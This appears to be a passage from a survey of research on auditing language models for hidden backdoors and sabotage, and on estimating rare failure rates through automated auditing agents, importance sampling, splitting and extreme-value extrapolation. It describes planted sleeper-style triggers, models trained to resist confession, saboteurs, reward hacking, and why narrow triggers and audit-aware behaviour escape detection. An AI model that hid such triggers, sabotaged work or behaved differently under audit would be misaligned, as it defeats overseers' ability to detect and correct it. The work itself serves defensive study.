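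These models were hard to expose because the auditors seldom reached the defection region, not because misbehaviour was hard to detect there. Two independent conversations in that region would reveal it with about 91% probability.

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance can screen inputs as they arrive. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, did this for language models that classify texts and give a short reason for each answer. They flagged answers whose reasons had unusually little to do with the text. On four common types of backdoor, with a threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless inputs, this method missed fewer successful attacks than any other detector they tried. It worked less well when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing reasons, and a more elaborate check only partly made up the difference.

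### Automated auditors

Language models can now carry out much of an audit. They write test inputs, read the answers, form a hypothesis and choose new inputs to check it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. It also found unplanted behaviours, including the tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. A separate agent found a hidden objective, but Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key, so this was not a black-box result.

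In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

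| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of generated user turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |

The three best tools overall were all black-box, and no tool that used the model's activations beat them. Each of the three used a second language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. Without this help, the same sampling methods were no better than ordinary chat. For example, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

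One model was trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. When the agent made the model write user turns, some of the invented users claimed to work there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. As with Hwang and Seok's FAST classifiers, harmless outputs led the tester to the trigger.

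Success rates depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

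These figures do not include false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A tester examining a new model also has to decide whether there is anything to find.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless models with no planted behaviour. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions. A researcher had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

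The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the individual transcripts in which the other two committed sabotage, but these cases were not visible in the averages or the summary. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. For rare failures, the worst result is more useful than the average, because a few extreme scores barely change the average. If three of 2,000 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.012.

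Auditors with access to the training data can sometimes skip the search. In an example from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent examined 12,000 training examples, saw that about half contained the same trigger string, and identified the backdoor exactly.

### What a failed search is worth

One verified failure is enough to show that the model has a defection region, however the tester found it. Verification matters because automated judges make mistakes. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of their judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of which were false alarms. A tester should also be able to reproduce the failure.

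A failed search is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how likely the search was to succeed if a defection region existed. Call this probability the power of the search. A failed search multiplies the odds of defection by one minus the power, assuming that the search never reports a failure in a flawless model. For a tester who starts with a 10% probability of defection, the results are:

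| Power of the search | Probability of defection after it fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The second row roughly matches the average on the hardest *AuditBench* models, and the third roughly matches the best overall result. If those rates applied to a new model, an audit that found nothing would reduce the probability of defection by between a fifth and a little over a half.

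Repeating a failed search adds less evidence than it seems to, because the second attempt may have the same blind spots. Suppose a search finds half of all possible behaviours 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average power is 50%. If ten attempts each had an independent 50% chance of success, they would all miss a defect with probability 0.1%. The actual probability is 17%, because each attempt usually misses the harder behaviours. Detection rates in real audits also vary by behaviour. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. Using different search methods is therefore more informative than repeating the same one.

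Small changes in setup can also change an audit's power to elicit failures. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor different background material and measured how badly coding agents appeared to behave. One behaviour, which judges scored from 1 to 10, was reward hacking, in which an agent uses an unintended workaround for an impossible task. When the auditor saw transcripts of the same agent on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same increase. Giving it an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

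The agents were the same throughout, so a low score in one setup could have led a tester to the wrong conclusion. The effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. A tester therefore cannot assume that a hint will improve the next search because it improved the last one.

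#### Measuring power with planted failures

Testers can estimate the power of a search by planting many known failures and counting how many it finds. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs, which only rules out a power below about 37% at 95% confidence. A search would have to find 29 out of 29 planted failures to show, at the same confidence, that its power is at least 90%. The people running the search must not know which models contain the planted failures, and the test should include clean models to measure false alarms.

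The estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The method of planting can also leave clues that natural failures lack. For example, text completion worked best on models trained on documents, which have the same format as the text it produces. Treutlein and colleagues warn that some of their saboteurs' confessions may have been a by-product of the training method. Their saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

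Planted failures can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confession, and Lamerton and Roger gave theirs an unusually narrow trigger. An accidental failure has had no such training and may show up in many contexts. Since nobody knows which planted failures most resemble natural ones, testers can plant several types and report the power for each, because an average would depend mostly on how many easy cases they had included.

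Even a varied set of planted models leaves out an important case if none of them reacts to the audit itself. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. To measure an audit's power to catch a model that behaves well when it recognises an audit, testers would have to plant failures that disappear when the model recognises one. Treutlein and colleagues leave this to future work.

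## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Finding a failure by search proves that it exists but doesn't show how often users will meet it, because the search is designed to favour unusual inputs. Counting failures in ordinary samples measures the rate directly, but requires a very large number of samples when failures are rare.

Suppose a failure has probability p per sample. Among n independent samples, the expected number of failures is np, and for small p its standard deviation is about √(np). As a share of the true rate, the typical error of the estimate is therefore

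√(np)/(np) = 1/√(np).

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes n = 100/p samples. That is a million samples for a rate of 10⁻⁴ and 10¹¹ for a rate of 10⁻⁹, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Seeing one failure takes far fewer samples, since about 3/p contain at least one with 95% probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) draws the same contrast for text that models have memorised.

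Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation can reduce the number of queries needed. Most methods based on them handle only one source of rarity, either that few inputs trigger the failure or that a fixed input triggers it in only a small share of sampled answers.

### Sampling from a riskier model

Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution Q under which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If the original model gives answer y with probability P(y), the estimate from n samples is

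(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. An answer that Q produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true rate, provided that Q can produce every failure that P can.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability 10⁻⁴, and a riskier version does so with probability 0.2. If the riskier version makes every harmful answer 2,000 times more likely, each one is weighted by 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the riskier version then contains about 100 harmful ones and estimates the original model's rate with a typical error of 9%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

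Real proposals are less even. Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the failure rate under Q. The term χ² measures how unevenly Q amplifies the different failures, and is zero if it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose the harmful answers take two forms, each with probability 0.00005. The riskier version writes the first form 20% of the time and the second only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost certainly not include the second form. The estimate is then about half the true rate, and because all the observed weights are equal, the error cannot be detected from the sample. If the second form does appear once, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 0.1, roughly a thousand times the true rate.

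#### Harmful answers to fixed requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many harmful answers a single sample misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without wording designed to defeat refusals. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 more.

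| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 samples for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every model and request, it was at most about one in 50,000, which could explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

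Angell and colleagues built riskier versions of the model with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations during generation. They kept each version close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 10⁻⁴.

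The comparison cannot confirm rates much below 10⁻⁴, because a single failure in 10,000 plain samples already gives that estimate. Some estimates were far lower, such as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. One of 25 rewordings of that request raised the estimate to 0.28. Even if the lower estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

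#### Reaching rarer failures

Yang and colleagues create the riskier version by changing the model's weights. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the model to increase a surrogate, a score that measures how close outputs are to the failure even when no sampled output fails. A penalty keeps the trained model from moving too far from the original.

They tested this on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by other means, such as GPT-2 using a particular token somewhere in a 50-token answer. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged a factor of about 16.

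The surrogate in these tests was based on the target token's own probability, which is an unusually good guide. For a complex failure, such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the surrogate on a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. They also warn that stable weights cannot rule out forms of failure absent from the samples.

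Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, amplify rare failures using the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They raise the probability of tokens that fine-tuning made less likely, going beyond the original model's probabilities until failures are common. When Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, 124 of 1,024 answers were insecure after strong amplification.

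They can reweight these failures or extrapolate from them. Let F(α) be the failure rate at amplification strength α, with α = 0 for the original model and α = −1 for the fine-tuned one. If the logarithm of the rate changes along a straight line with slope s, the rate at another strength β is

ln F(β) = ln F(α) + (β − α)s.

The token probabilities of the sampled failures are enough to estimate s, so the tester needs only one batch of labelled answers. Across 41 targets, 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Each batch had 1,024 labelled answers, and the tester used a separate scan, which needed no labels, to choose the amplification strength.

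Reweighting was much worse when the amplified model wrote different failing programs from the fine-tuned one. On one task with a true rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, none of the failing programs from the direct count appeared in the amplified batch. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. For an earlier checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run, tested on the same task, the amplified batch contained 90% of the directly counted failures. Reweighting was 32% too high and extrapolation was five times too high. An auditor would not know which case applied, because measuring the overlap requires the direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

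Token probabilities can also reduce the error without a riskier model. Each time a model writes a token, it calculates the probabilities of all the alternatives, so an answer can provide evidence about a rare word that it does not contain. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* to improve estimates of several quantities, including rare-event probabilities. They report substantially lower variance than plain and importance sampling with a similar amount of computation.

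### When the inputs are rare

Wu and Hilton introduced the input-side problem for language models in 2024, following earlier work on image classifiers. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal strings and sequences of Spanish words. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each model's top-scoring next token was a particular rare target. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, so few that plain sampling would almost never have produced the target.

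Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by gradients towards inputs likely to produce the target. One adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately and worked better on smaller models. The other changed inputs one token at a time and could account for interactions between tokens, which helped on larger models.

Importance sampling over inputs is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating the probability from the model's activations, which does not require finding such an input. Their best method of this kind split each activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It beat plain sampling but not the two importance-sampling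 methods, and its independence assumption can be wrong.

Importance sampling is easier when failures are common enough to reveal which inputs are risky. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns where a model tends to fail and concentrates test questions there. The paper reports relative errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. At a failure rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to reach that precision.

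### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting requires a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, where reaching Lₖ counts as failure, the failure rate is

P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ Lₖ | score ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

For example, a tester draws 1,000 samples and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the threshold. The tester makes small random changes to the 100 to produce 900 more samples that also pass the threshold, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. Six steps, each with a probability of 0.1, give an estimated rate of 10⁻⁶ from 5,500 samples. If all the new samples were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million samples to match it. In practice, the altered samples resemble the ones they came from, so the error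 is larger.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting with access only to text. A fixed rule turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens from a small open model's vocabulary, so changing the numbers slightly can produce a related prompt. In one experiment, the score was the length of the answer, and an answer of at least 20,000 tokens counted as a failure.

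For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure rate was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 evaluations, while the same number of random prompts would produce only about one failure. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 evaluations. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim to have validated the method for much rarer events.

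The rate also depends on which small model supplies the vocabulary. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extremely repetitive answers was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. These prompts are not typical user requests, so Eshra and colleagues use the results to compare models, not to predict failure rates in deployment.

Splitting can also work on partly written answers to a fixed request. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of answers at intervals and group them using the model's internal activations. They copy answers in groups with few answers and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, they can replace one unfinished answer that has a weight of 0.01 with 20 copies that each have a weight of 0.0005, then let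 the model finish each copy differently. The total weight of the failing answers estimates the failure rate. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but it becomes more precise only if the groups help predict which answers will fail.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. It fits a distribution to the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, then moves through that distribution towards activations that would produce the target token. This avoids the zero estimates that occur when a search finds no triggering input, but the estimate depends on how well the distribution fits. The method often did better than Wu and Hilton's activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Theirs tended to overestimate, which was an advantage when underestimates counted much more heavily.

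A related approach changes complete answers step by step. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study a small story-writing model's answers with extreme readability scores. Some were highly repetitive text that no person would write, even though the model assigned them a high probability. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach produced no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

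### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues forecast failures from inputs that have not yet caused any. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, for example, even if the evaluation set contains only 1,000 queries.

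The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has −ln p = 16 (p ≈ 10⁻⁷) and the riskiest in 1,000 has −ln p = 8 (p ≈ 0.0003). The forecast is then 4 for 10,000 queries (p ≈ 0.02) and 2 for 100,000 (p ≈ 0.14). So even if every request in a small test looks safe, a large deployment can include a much riskier one.

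The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls exponentially and is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They justify this choice mainly by analogy with how language models' prediction error falls with more training.

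In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To avoid sampling thousands of answers to every query, they used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate the probability that it would produce one particular harmful sentence. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in larger sets.

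Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude. Across all set sizes, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores.

A single target sentence misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether they contained a key term. The forecast was correct in 75% of the cases where no query in the small set had an elicitation probability above one half but at least one in the larger set did. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate each query's probability with less computation, then forecast the risk of unseen queries.

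These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The largest experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so they do not show whether the line stays straight over billions of queries.

### What the newest methods require

The six methods published between July and October 2026 differ in where the rarity lies and in the access they need.

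| Source | Approach | Where the rarity lies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Splitting in activation space | Inputs | Weights and activations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Splitting over prompts | Inputs | Text only |
| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling from a retrained model | Outputs | Weights |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Amplification, then extrapolation or reweighting | Outputs | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |
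| Liu and colleagues | Splitting over partly written answers | Outputs | Weights and activations |
| Re and colleagues | Variance reduction during sampling | Outputs | Token probabilities |

Only Eshra and colleagues' method is strictly a black-box test, since it needs only text access. But it requires an artificial prompt distribution and a failure that the tester can score by degree.

### A sharp trigger

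Suppose a model always misbehaves on one input in ten million and never on the rest. In a billion uses, it would misbehave about 100 times. A tester would need about 30 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour, and a billion to estimate its rate to within 10%.

A set of 1,000 random inputs has a 99.99% chance of containing no trigger. Every elicitation probability is then 0, every score ψ is minus infinity, and no line can be fitted. Real language models give ordinary inputs tiny positive probabilities, which makes a fit possible, but the fit still fails to predict the triggers. Suppose −ln p is 50 for the riskiest input in 100 and 45 for the riskiest in 1,000. The line then predicts a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ for the riskiest input in ten million, when the true value is 1. A model without the trigger would give the same 1,000 measurements and the same forecast.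 Extreme value theory cannot correct this error, because a sample without triggers contains no information about the part of the tail where they lie.

Importance sampling works only if the proposal distribution produces inputs that contain the trigger. If half the proposed inputs contain it, five samples have a 97% chance of revealing the behaviour, and the weights correct for how rare the trigger is in ordinary use. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no clear way to build such a proposal, and finding one is the same problem as adversarial search. If the trigger is a particular news event and the proposal favours rude or dangerous requests, the estimate will probably be zero however many samples the tester draws. The sample variance will then be zero too, so the result will look precise.

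Splitting fails at the first step. All 1,000 initial inputs have a score of 0, so no threshold separates promising inputs from the rest, and making small random changes to them is an undirected search. Suppose instead that the trigger, still present in one input in ten million, consists of seven independent features, each present in one input in ten, and that each feature makes the answers slightly worse. Splitting would then reach the trigger in seven steps, each with a probability of 0.1, using about 6,400 samples, because the tester could see progress toward it.

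The ideal score for splitting an answer as the model writes it is the probability that the answer will eventually fail. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the first token, this probability is the failure rate the tester wants to estimate. Learning a good substitute from examples is also difficult when almost none of them contain a failure.

Output-side methods estimate a given request's failure rate more precisely, but here that does not help the tester choose a request that triggers the failure. An ordinary request has a failure rate of zero, so even a perfect estimator would return zero, and one plain sample is enough to reveal the failure on a triggering request.

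The activation methods can also miss a trigger, even though they don't need to find an input that causes the bad output. They fit a distribution to the final activations on ordinary inputs and calculate the probability that an activation drawn from it would produce the bad output. They therefore give the same estimate for two models with the same final layer and the same activations on every sampled input, even if one has a trigger in its earlier layers. Wu and Hilton hope that later methods will make more use of a model's internal workings.

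### Failures with smooth tails

These methods work best when near misses are much more common than failures and resemble them. For example, a model that almost always refuses a harmful request may still have a small chance of answering it, and that chance can rise gradually as the wording changes. Jones and colleagues' forecasts and Angell and colleagues' sampling both use this pattern.

Overlong answers also have a natural scale, because an answer must reach 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Reichherzer and colleagues gradually reverse the effect of safety fine-tuning, and some coding errors that it had made rare gradually become more common. Their extrapolation is accurate only while this change is close to linear, and it tends to overestimate the failure rate if the measurement comes from a point where failures are already near their maximum rate.

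The same can be true of some misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were artificial and had only two options, and the model had no apparent reason to hide its preferences.

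A planted trigger also has a smooth edge if similar phrases sometimes activate it, although adversarial training can remove that edge.

A model can have both smooth and sharp failures, and an accurate forecast of the smooth ones does not bound the rate of the sharp ones. Suppose a tester sees no failures on 1,000 random inputs and correctly extrapolates from them that refusals will break down once in a million uses. Without further assumptions, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that a sharp trigger occurs in at most about 0.3% of uses, which is 3,000 times the forecast rate.
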